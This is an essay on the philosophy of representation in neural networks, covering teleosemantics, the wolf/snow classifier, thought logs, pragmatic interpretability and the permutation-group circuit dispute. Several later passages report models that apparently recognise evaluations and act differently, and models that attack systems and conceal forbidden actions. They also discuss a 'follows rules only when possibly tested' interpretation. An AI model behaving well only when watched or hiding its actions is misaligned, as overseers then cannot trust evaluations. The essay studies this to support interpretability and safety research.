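Here H(X) is our uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose half the passages in a collection contain a lie. A feature that is active on exactly those passages carries 1 bit of information about whether a passage contains a lie. A feature that is wrong on a tenth of the passages with a lie and a tenth of those without one carries about 0.53 bits.

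Such information is very common. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, though few would call it a representation of excitement in the sense that matters to psychology. Information also fails to account for mistakes. If a woman puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, she may reach left for things on her right. Her visual states carry as much information as before, because each still corresponds to a particular arrangement of objects, yet they seem to misrepresent where the objects are.

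Causal theories say, roughly, that a state represents whatever normally causes it. On this view, a language model trained only on text seems unable to represent cats, because no cat has ever affected it directly. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing affects the model. They add that the causal connection can take other forms. For example, a low barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since falling air pressure causes both.

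Teleosemantic theories explain mistakes better. They hold that a state's content depends on its function, which is whatever natural selection or a similar process selected it for. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, so we can say it has failed. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating predators misrepresents when it occurs without a predator present. Ruth Millikan emphasises the systems that use a state, while Karen Neander emphasises the systems that produce it. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution.

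Shea's version suits neural networks. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection, because weights that reduce the network's errors tend to persist. Unlike genetic mutation, which is random, training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces errors, but they think this difference doesn't affect content. In both cases there is a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

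It is less clear which goal counts when a network has had several. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that language models are usually trained in stages with different objectives. BERT first learned to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence followed another, and researchers could then train it to judge grammar. A state formed in the first stage might be useful for something else in the second, and selection would then give it two candidate functions.

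### Harding's three tests on one feature

Harding makes tests out of the three conditions that Geiger and colleagues borrowed (information, use and possible misrepresentation). Many of these theories share those conditions, and Harding does not choose between the theories. In an example Harding invents, BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose the researcher has found a direction in BERT's activations that seems to mark verbs.

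To test for information, she could train a probe to tell nouns from verbs using only the activation along that direction, then test it on new sentences. To test for use, she could erase the information while disturbing the rest of the activations as little as possible, and see whether BERT gets worse at judging grammar. If BERT does just as well without it, the information is there but BERT doesn't rely on it.

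To test for misrepresentation, she would check that "waltzes" has the activation typical of a verb, then replace that activation with one typical of a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the wrong activation probably caused the mistake. Conversely, making a noun register as a verb should cause new mistakes in sentences that BERT had judged correctly.

Researchers have met the first two conditions in a real network. Othello-GPT was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein recount that probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited those activations to represent a different piece on a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. To meet the third condition, they could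 look for illegal moves that the model predicts because it misrepresents a square, and check that it stops predicting them when they correct that representation.

The third condition has the weakest support as a guide to what a state represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a requirement that any theory of content should meet, not as something that determines content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves it out of a list of four conditions that together suffice for representation. He also rejects the idea that representation requires success. Someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto. So when a network performs badly, the fault may lie in how it uses a state rather than in the state itself.

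The same doubt applies to "waltzes". The direction may mark words that are *usually* verbs. If "waltzes" is usually a verb, its activation is correct, and BERT's mistake is to rely on the word's usual role instead of the rest of the sentence. Replacing the activation would help BERT on either interpretation. Harding's tests can show that a proposed content fits a state, but a rival content may fit it too, and an activation that is an error on one interpretation may be correct on the other.

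### The frog and the wolf

Jerry Fodor named this difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a mental state that dogs normally cause. In poor light, a horse causes it too. We want to say that the state represents a dog and is mistaken about the horse. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one might represent "dog or horse in poor light", in which case it is never wrong.

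The most famous example is a frog that snaps its tongue at flies. Some state in its brain detects the fly and triggers the tongue. Bergman lists three things this state could plausibly represent: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. A BB pellet can trigger the same state, though nobody thinks the state represents pellets.

Natural selection alone doesn't settle whether the frog's state represents flies, food, or small, dark, moving objects. Where frogs evolved, the small, dark, moving objects within reach were mostly flies, and the flies were food. Frogs that caught one therefore caught the others, and selection would have favoured them under any of the three descriptions. Neander considers the similar case of toads and takes the state to represent small, dark, moving objects, because those are what it responds to. Millikan's emphasis on use suggests that the state represents food,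 since swallowing pellets does a frog no good. When a pellet flies past, the state is accurate if Neander is right and mistaken if it represents food.

This kind of tie is the main objection to teleosemantics, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*. One response is to accept that the frog's state has no determinate content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* warns that many states in the human brain would then probably lack determinate content too, which would be hard to reconcile with much of cognitive science. Indeterminacy in frogs alone would matter less, because biologists can describe what sets off the tongue and what the frog eats without deciding which of them the state represents.

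The problem takes a very clear form in machine learning. Take the classifier that mistook snow for wolves, and suppose that in its training photographs every wolf stood in snow and no other picture had any snow in it. Let W(x) be 1 if photograph x shows a wolf, and S(x) be 1 if it shows snow. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error on n photographs:

Total error = Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where yᵢ = W(xᵢ) = S(xᵢ)

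Here f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for photograph i and yᵢ is its label. Replacing W with S changes none of the labels and none of the adjustments to the weights. We therefore can't tell from these adjustments alone whether training selected a state for detecting wolves or for detecting snow.

Testing the classifier on a photograph of a wolf on grass shows whether it responds to wolves or to snow, but not which it *ought* to respond to. If the content is snow, the classifier's response to an empty snowy field is correct, and its owners are wrong to use it as a wolf detector. If the content is wolves, that response is an error. Kripke's sceptic raised the same difficulty about a machine's errors.

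On Fodor's own theory, the classifier's state represents snow. He held that a painted mule can make someone think of zebras only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still have this effect if nobody painted mules. The thought is therefore about zebras. Similarly, wolves activate the classifier's state only through the snow around them, whereas snow activates it even without a wolf. Researchers can test this dependence by experiment, an advantage over theories that rely on the distant past. But Fodor's theory also makes it hard for a badly trained classifier to be wrong, because the state represents whatever shortcut the classifier has learned.

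Someone who favours the wolf interpretation can point to the source of the labels. The person who labelled the photographs wrote "wolf" because she saw a wolf, and would have done the same if the wolf had been on grass. So the labels depended on the wolves, even though wolves and snow coincided in the training data. This is a good reply in the wolf case, but it has an unwelcome consequence for the hypothetical reporter that answers questions about a diamond in a vault. The people who labelled its training examples would have labelled a convincing fake video "safe". By the same reasoning, the reporter's function is to give the answers that people would believe, so it is working correctly when it calls the fake video "safe". To call that answer a mistake, we have to appeal to what the developers wanted, which we can't learn from the training labels alone.

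Features inside a language model are an even harder case for this view, because the only label during the first stage of training is the next fragment of text. Nobody labels passages as deceptive or honest. If a feature for deception forms, it forms because it helps predict text, and a feature for something that always accompanied deception in the training text would have helped equally.

### Identical weights, different histories

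If content depends on history, two physically identical things can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating an exact duplicate of a living man. This Swampman would walk and talk like the original, but classical teleosemantics implies that none of his thoughts would be about anything, because nothing had selected his brain states for any purpose. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls the lack of content in such a creature "an arguably bad result". Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire some as he learned from his surroundings.

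A chance duplicate of a trained network is about as unlikely as Swampman, but deliberate copies are easy to make, and ordinary ones seem to cause teleosemantics little trouble. People copy a network because the original works, so the copy can inherit the original's functions, much as an animal's organs inherit their functions from its parents' organs.

A more difficult case involves two companies that train identical networks on the wolf photographs, starting from the same weights and showing the pictures in the same order. One company wants to detect wolves, and the other wants to detect snow. Because wolves and snow coincide in the photographs, both companies label them with the same 1s and 0s. If their computers also do the arithmetic identically, the trained weights will be identical. Both networks output 1 for an empty snowy field. If the trainers' aims determine content, the first network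 is wrong and the second is right, but nobody could tell this by examining the networks.

Some ordinary representations also work this way, so the case need not refute the theory. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a photograph of one of two identical twins. It resembles both equally, but it is a picture of the twin who stood in front of the camera. The content of the two classifiers could likewise be determinate but depend on facts outside them. In that case, someone with complete access to a network's weights and activations would still lack some of the facts that determine its content. Someone who downloads another company's network might need its training records to know whether an output is a mistake.

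If the snow company sells its classifier to a wolf sanctuary, and the staff correct it whenever it reports a wolf that isn't there, under Shea's theory their corrections could give it a new function. For a while, its states might not be specifically about either snow or wolves.

What a feature represents can depend on a network's surroundings as well as its history. In a thought experiment of Putnam's, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Putnam argued that the word "water" refers to H₂O when we use it and to XYZ when people there do. If both planets had produced the same text, language models trained on them could have identical weights and yet refer to different liquids. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could take facts about the environment into account where they know them, or restrict themselves to what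 he calls narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. For instance, the description "the clear liquid around here" fits H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Interpreters who use only narrow content lose little when explaining what a model will do next.

### Radical interpretation and thought logs

Interpretivists start with the whole system instead of a single state. They hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of it. In 1973 Davidson developed Quine's idea of radical translation into a programme of this kind, which he called "radical interpretation". His interpreter can use only facts about behaviour. Lewis replied the next year with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means.

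Chalmers wants interpretability research to do something similar for AI systems. He argues that knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough, because *kill* and *humans* might both be active whether the network represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the complete proposition, the system could believe it, want it or merely suppose it. Chalmers calls the search for these attitudes propositional interpretability. He uses "attitude" loosely, to avoid disputes about minds. In his sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of 70.

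His long-term aim is a thought log, an automatic record of a system's attitudes as they change. For example, a chess program's log might record its goal of winning, its 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, then its goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. Sparse autoencoders can supply lists of concepts for such a log. To recover whole propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy", one group has built probes that first find names and countries in a model's activations and then determine which name goes with which country. Evans's reply to Quine depends on this kind of mechanism.

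Even when researchers change what seems to be a model's belief, it can be hard to say what the model believes afterwards. Chalmers describes a language model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". The travel advice makes most sense if the model believes that the tower is in Rome, but the failure to complete the sentence is evidence against that.

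*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, makes a more general objection. If attitudes are whatever best rationalises a system's behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. There may then be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and the log will depend on choices that the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract gives no example, but decision theory supplies one. Suppose an AI agent can run a computer command immediately or ask a person first, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected value. Here are two logs of its attitudes:

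| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to the command being harmful | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value it places on running a harmless command | 10 | 16 |
| Value it places on running a harmful command | −90 | −36 |
| Expected value of running the command | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 | 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 36 = −10 |
| Expected value of asking first | 0 | 0 |

Both logs explain why the agent asks. In Log A, it thinks harm is unlikely but would mind it very much. In Log B, it thinks harm is as likely as not but would mind it less. The trick works for any number of possibilities. If p(s) is the probability of a possibility s and v(s) is the value of an action's outcome in it, we can choose any positive number k(s) and use the fact that:

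p(s) × v(s) = [p(s) × k(s)] × [v(s) / k(s)]

Log B uses a k of 0.625 for "harmless" and 2.5 for "harmful", which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If we adjust the values of every action's outcomes in the same way, the two logs match on every choice between actions whose value depends on whether the command is harmful. They still match after new evidence if the agent updates its probabilities by the standard rule, because the extra factors still cancel. So we can't tell from the agent's choices alone which log is right.

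One could add stricter standards of rationality. If a fifth of similar commands have turned out to be harmful, the agent is more reasonable according to Log A, because the probability in that log fits the evidence. Interpretivists commonly rely on this kind of charity. But the assumption is awkward for safety, because one reason to keep a thought log is to find out whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable. Lewis's preference for natural interpretations doesn't help, since neither set of numbers is more natural than the other.

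A better reply is to look for the probability inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations encoded, in an orderly geometric pattern, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. If a similar state in the agent stood at 0.2 before it considered what to do, and changed with the evidence about harmful commands, that would be a good reason to prefer Log A. This evidence would be unavailable to Davidson, who restricted interpreters to behaviour, but Lewis and Chalmers could use it. Chalmers also appeals to information and use to determine content, not to rationality alone. The objection is therefore much stronger against Davidson's kind of interpretivism than against thought logging in general. The abstract concludes only that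 we must either reject interpretivism or justify strict constraints.

Finding a state that encodes a probability wouldn't settle what it is the probability of. A state with the value 0.2 might be the agent's probability that the command is harmful, or its probability that a human reviewer would call it harmful. If the two coincided throughout training, changing that state would make the agent more or less cautious on either reading, and anyone logging the agent's beliefs would still have to decide which one to record.

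## The view that interpretations are judged by what they predict and control

Someone who logs an AI agent's beliefs may have to decide whether a state represents the probability of harm or the probability that a reviewer would see harm. A pragmatist would first ask what the log is for. Either entry will do for predicting whether the agent will stop and ask a person, as long as the reviewers are reliable, but the choice matters a great deal for deciding whether the agent can work without reviewers. On this view, several interpretations of a network may be correct, and researchers should choose the one that best serves a stated purpose.

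Williams and colleagues apply the idea to how a network should be divided into parts. A larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) often splits one feature into several narrower ones, which looks like a defect if the network has one true set of features. They compare this with biology, where one researcher studies a neuron firing and another studies the ion channels that make it fire, and neither has a better claim to be studying the real mechanism. The comparison supports only part of their view, because ion channels are parts of neurons and biologists can accept both descriptions, while rival labels for a feature may contradict each other.

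### Questions, glosses and patterns

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the question is incomplete until we know what the alternatives are. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why Adam and not Eve, or why the apple and not some other fruit. Similarly, we can ask why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when adding 36 and 59. It answered 95 and not 94 because one pathway computed the last digit. The last digit alone can't rule out 85, so to explain why it didn't answer 85 we have to cite another pathway, which estimated the size of the sum. Both explanations are correct, so neither is the only one.

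Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, separates a computational theory from a gloss on it. The theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes and by what steps. The gloss connects that function to things we care about, and we choose it to suit the occasion. For the small network with two inputs near the start of this report, the theory is that the output equals 1 − |x₁ − x₂|. "The two faces wear the same expression" and "the two coins landed alike" are both glosses. On this view, arguments about content matter much less. The frog's state can stand for flies when we explain how frogs stay fed, and for small, dark, moving objects when we explain how their eyes work. Egan's distinction doesn't answer Kripke, though, because she assumes there is a fact about which function the system computes.

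Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to test whether an interpretation captures a real pattern. A pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them, even with a few errors. The hand-built adder outputs 5 for 68 + 57, and a list of its outputs for pairs from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. "It adds" replaces that list with two words and is wrong only once, so addition is a real pattern by this standard. A longer description, "It adds, except that 68 + 57 gives 5", removes the error, and we can choose between the two by how much one error matters to us. Dennett also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that no deeper fact would decide between them.

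### From implementation to explanation

Geiger and colleagues respond similarly to the theorem that, with unrestricted recodings, every algorithm for a task fits every suitable network. They count each fit as an implementation but think most of them explain little. They think that if we hesitate to say M*, the circuit that skips a step, *really* runs the original algorithm, it is because of our sense of what makes a good explanation.

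They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we wanted to explain one network, at one moment, on a fixed list of inputs, but we are almost never in that position. We see only a sample of what a network does, we want to know how it will behave after more training, and nobody can list every input for a task like summarising a text. So a good explanation has to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

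They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do it with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can tell up from down but still fails with the arrows, we would conclude that she never represented sameness in general, but at best sameness among faces.

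Further training can also distinguish algorithms that a recoding makes interchangeable. Suppose each rule in M* and in the original algorithm is a table, and one lesson changes one entry. We teach both systems to answer 1 instead of 0 on the input (0, 0, 1, 0). In the original algorithm, suppose the lesson changes b₂'s entry for the second pair, (1, 0), which now counts as a match. In M*, the lesson changes d₂'s entry for the whole input.

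| Input | Both, before the lesson | Original algorithm, after | M*, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No input distinguished the two systems before the lesson, but three of these four do afterwards. The result depends on the systems learning one entry at a time, and a different learning rule could give a different table. Geiger and colleagues accept the general point that to predict what a system will do after more training, we need to know how it learns, which a claim about what it implements doesn't tell us.

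They expect an explanation to carry over to new inputs when its mapping uses states native to the way the network works. This gives some support to linear maps, but they think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Much remains to be shown, because their answer works only if predictive success does separate good mappings from bad ones.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

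The best evidence that it can comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. (Thomas Icard co-wrote both this paper and the philosophical paper that relies on it.) They asked whether knowing the algorithm behind a model's correct answers helps predict when the model will go wrong on altered versions of the task. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, ranging from indirect object identification (working out who receives something in a sentence) to multiple-choice exams. For each task they made two altered versions, for instance by adding typos or changing the language, that kept the problem the same but lowered the model's accuracy.

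Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model completes an altered sentence about Alice and Bob with "Alice", the first name. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the position of the correct name, which the researchers have already located in the model with a learned rotation. They copy the variable's value from this run into the model's run on an ordinary sentence about Carol and Dave, which the model is known to complete correctly. If the model used the variable to reach "Alice", it should now answer "Carol". They repeat this with many ordinary sentences, and the more often the model gives the predicted answer, the more likely they consider "Alice" to be correct.

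In the paper, the expected position can come either from the model's answer, as here, or from the sentence itself. Only the first is much of a prediction, because anyone who can work out the position from the sentence can just check the answer.

They compared this with two other kinds of method. One uses the probability the model gives its own answer. The other trains a probe on activations to tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of what those activations do. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

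| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy, before and after | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in a given range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who received the object? New language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
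| Multiple choice, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten altered settings. In the price task, the most instructive case, the probe scored higher on ordinary prompts (0.955 to 0.907), so a researcher who looked only at those would have preferred it. But when the prices were written in another currency format, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation had found something that helped to produce the right answers, not just something that correlated with them in dollars, as the probe had.

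Still, the advantage partly depends on knowing how to read the model's output. The 0.856 score comes from a version that sorts each answer into yes or no before comparing, while a version that compares the first few tokens directly scored 0.624 on the same prompts. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, causal methods did no better than the model's confidence, probably because subjects such as international law and abstract algebra share little except the question format, so no one has identified more than a fragment of the algorithm.

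Huang and colleagues also compared these scores with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The two rose together until IIA approached 1, after which they were no longer clearly related. Some activations in early layers had nearly perfect IIA but predicted errors poorly, perhaps because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is correct. When two locations for a variable have similar IIA, the researchers suggest preferring the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

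They didn't compare rival algorithms with each other, or rotations with the elaborate maps that fit untrained networks. A natural next experiment would test Llama's supposed "carry the 1" variable. If it is genuine, its value should help predict which sums Llama gets wrong when the numbers are longer or written in words. If a variable that carries a 7 predicts these errors just as well, the predictive test will have failed to rule out a very doubtful algorithm.

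### What each purpose requires

How much a researcher needs to know about a feature depends on what she wants to do with it. Joshi and colleagues make this precise by asking which recodings of the activations would leave a given task unharmed. Suppose a network stores a review's sentiment, s, and its topic, t, and a researcher recovers these two mixtures instead:

u = s + t

v = s − t

She can sort reviews by sentiment just as well with u and v, because s = (u + v)/2 and a linear classifier can find that sum. The same is true of any invertible linear mixture. But if she wants to change the sentiment without changing the topic, treating u as the sentiment won't work, because raising u by 1 raises both s and t by a half. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering requires related concepts to stay in their own group of coordinates, and that editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying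 each coordinate separately.

Joshi and colleagues use the same approach to ask which evidence supports which general claim, borrowing a ladder of three rungs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example about refusals uses the lower two, observation and intervention. The top rung concerns whether *this* jailbroken model would have refused *this* prompt if the feature had been different. With a network, unlike a patient, we can often rerun the same case with the change made, though we still have to decide what else to hold fixed. No rung by itself shows that the result will hold for new kinds of prompts, so they want researchers to state what has to stay the same between the old prompts and the new ones.

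Researchers who surveyed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers in a pilot study judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. A common pattern was to find *a* circuit by intervention and then write about *the* circuit. They counted verbs like "encodes" as causal claims but acknowledge that some writers may use such verbs out of habit, so the survey is a better measure of papers' wording than of their authors' mistakes.

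### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It first measured how well they reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda thinks it learned little from this. It then tried using them for particular jobs. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better than SAEs for detecting or changing a concept that the researchers already had in mind. It was easier to make progress on whether SAEs were useful for each of these purposes than on whether their features are the right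 units, and the answer differed between the two purposes.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that the team used to aim to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms by breaking the networks into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer Claude models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the causes need to be investigated.

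The team already had a tool suited to this aim in its natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that they helped auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and that the researchers checked such findings with independent methods. Lindsey still does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

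Neither change of aims commits anyone to the philosophical view. A team can believe that a complete and correct explanation exists and still decide that it would take too long to find. Some researchers think it may be easier to find than that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. If this holds up for language models, it would weaken the practical case for accepting less than a complete and correct explanation. It wouldn't make each interpretation unique, since Méloux and colleagues found many explanations even for networks with only a few neurons.

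### Where nobody can check

One worry about judging interpretations by their predictions is that two of them may make the same predictions in every case anyone can check but differ in the cases that matter. For example, "this model follows the rules" and "this model follows the rules whenever it might be under test" predict the same result for every test that the model could recognise as a test. They differ in what they predict about unsupervised work, which is what the model's developer most wants to know about.

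Examining a model's internals can help researchers evaluate its behaviour. Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, apparently because it detected that they were evaluations. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. But what the new measurements mean depends on what the subtraction removed. If the subtracted direction marks prompts that look artificial, a model that recognises a realistic test by some other sign will still recognise it. The researchers chose the direction because it was useful, but they still need to know roughly what it represents before they can rely on the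 result.

Joshi and colleagues raise a general version of this objection to pragmatic interpretability. They argue that success on a practice task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the practice task but fail at the real goal. I think they are right.

A pragmatist can accept it too, by specifying which predictions count. If an interpretation is good when its predictions have passed every check so far, the view is dangerous, because the rule-follower and test-spotter interpretations count as equally good. Requiring the predictions to be true, including those nobody will ever check, distinguishes the two, and one of them is wrong about the model. This second version is safer but much less distinctive, because whether a model would break the rules when unobserved doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

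### Success as evidence

If an interpretation keeps predicting correctly in new settings, the natural explanation is that it describes something in the network. Van Fraassen resisted this kind of argument about science in general. He said the success of current theories is no more surprising than the fact that mice run from cats, since the mice that didn't run are gone. Likewise, researchers drop interpretations that fail, so the ones we read about are bound to have a good record.

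This reply is weaker against Huang and colleagues. They located the variables and tuned their methods on ordinary prompts before applying them to altered ones, so they could not have used the altered prompts to discard failures beforehand. Journals may still prefer to publish successes, however. Huang and colleagues also give a realist explanation of their results, that features the model uses to get its answers predict those answers better than features that merely accompany them. A pragmatist seems to gain little by declining to give this explanation.

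But success supports only the part of an interpretation that the predictions depend on. In the three-neuron XOR network, "either but not both" and "one without the other" predict the same result in every possible experiment, so each success supports both equally. This is evidence for the causal structure they share, but not that either is the network's one true algorithm. Dennett's position fits this case well, since both patterns are real and there is no further fact that would make one right and the other wrong.

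### Whose purpose decides

People who judge interpretations relative to a purpose can choose the purpose, but they mostly can't choose which interpretation serves it best. The developer decides whether she wants to detect a known concept or discover an unexpected one, but she doesn't decide whether an SAE or a simple probe does that better.

The trouble arises when a purpose is stated in the disputed words. A developer who wants an alarm for deception has to score it on a set of passages, and a person has to decide which passages are deceptive. This is appropriate for the alarm, because it is meant to detect what people mean by deception, regardless of the network's own concepts. The wolf sanctuary can judge its classifier in the same way, without settling whether the classifier represents wolves or snow.

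An investigator who asks whether a model knew that the computer system it attacked was real has a different purpose. She wants to know what the model took to be true, which Egan would treat as a gloss. A pragmatist can replace her question with testable ones, such as whether the model would have stopped if the prompt had said plainly that the system was real, and whether the same internal state changes when the model reads that sentence. She can usually use the answers to decide whether to retrain the model or repair the test. If she has all the answers and still asks whether the model *really* knew, the pragmatist has to say, as Quine would have, that there is nothing more to find out.

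## Whether independent analyses of the same network agree

Most of the rival interpretations so far came from people who were looking for rivals. Quine invented the "undetached rabbit parts" translation, and Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks for every explanation that fits. These cases don't show whether rivals also turn up when separate teams try to find out how the same kind of network works. If indeterminacy matters in practice, careful teams should settle on conflicting readings and keep them however many tests they run. Otherwise, further tests should bring them closer to agreement. Agreement wouldn't refute Quine, since two linguists who both write "rabbit" may only share a habit. But lasting disagreement among competent people with access to all the weights would be good evidence for his view.

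### Two readings of a network that combines shuffles

The best-documented dispute is about small networks that learn to combine shuffles. Three cards in the order ABC can be rearranged in six ways, counting the one that leaves them alone. Doing any two of these shuffles in a row has the same effect as doing a single one of the six. For example, swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Each shuffle can also be undone by one of the six. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. The network receives two shuffles as arbitrary codes and has to output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one and then the other. The researchers mostly used five cards, which gives 120 shuffles and 14,400 pairs.

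In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that replaces the members of a group with matrices. (This sense of "representation" is unrelated to content.) If the positions of three cards are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. To score a possible answer, the network applies the reverse of that answer to the combined shuffle and adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix, a sum called the trace. If the answer is right, the two cancel and the trace is 2. If it is wrong, the result is either a reflection, with a trace of 0, or a rotation, with a trace of −1.

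Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They thought that the neurons keep track of individual cards. To find out whether card A ends up third, a network needs to know where the first shuffle puts A, and from which position the second shuffle fills third place. A ends up third exactly when these are the same position. So a neuron can take one number from each shuffle and add them:

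| Position | If the first shuffle puts A here | If the second shuffle fills third place from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 |

The total is 0 if A ends up third and nonzero otherwise. In the example, both shuffles give position 2, and A ends up third. The shuffles that put A in a given place form what mathematicians call a coset, hence the paper's title. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can score each answer by how many cards it puts in the right place.

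The two accounts describe different calculations, but their scores for the example are nearly the same:

| Proposed final order | Trace | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| BCA (correct) | 2 | 3 |
| BAC, ACB or CBA | 0 | 1 |
| ABC or CAB | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the number of cards in the right place, including for five cards. This weakens some of the best evidence that the network uses matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that traces from two representations account for 84.8 per cent of the variation in a network's output scores. Stander and colleagues replied that a network counting cosets would produce the same correlation.

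Stander and colleagues also found a result that the matrix account gives no reason to expect. A neuron in these networks outputs 0 whenever its total is negative, so totals of −2 and 0 give the same output, and the neuron needs a partner with the opposite signs. If the neurons test whether a total is 0, they should work better with a rule that turns −2 into 2. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the remaining error in the output probabilities shrank.

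### A proof as a test

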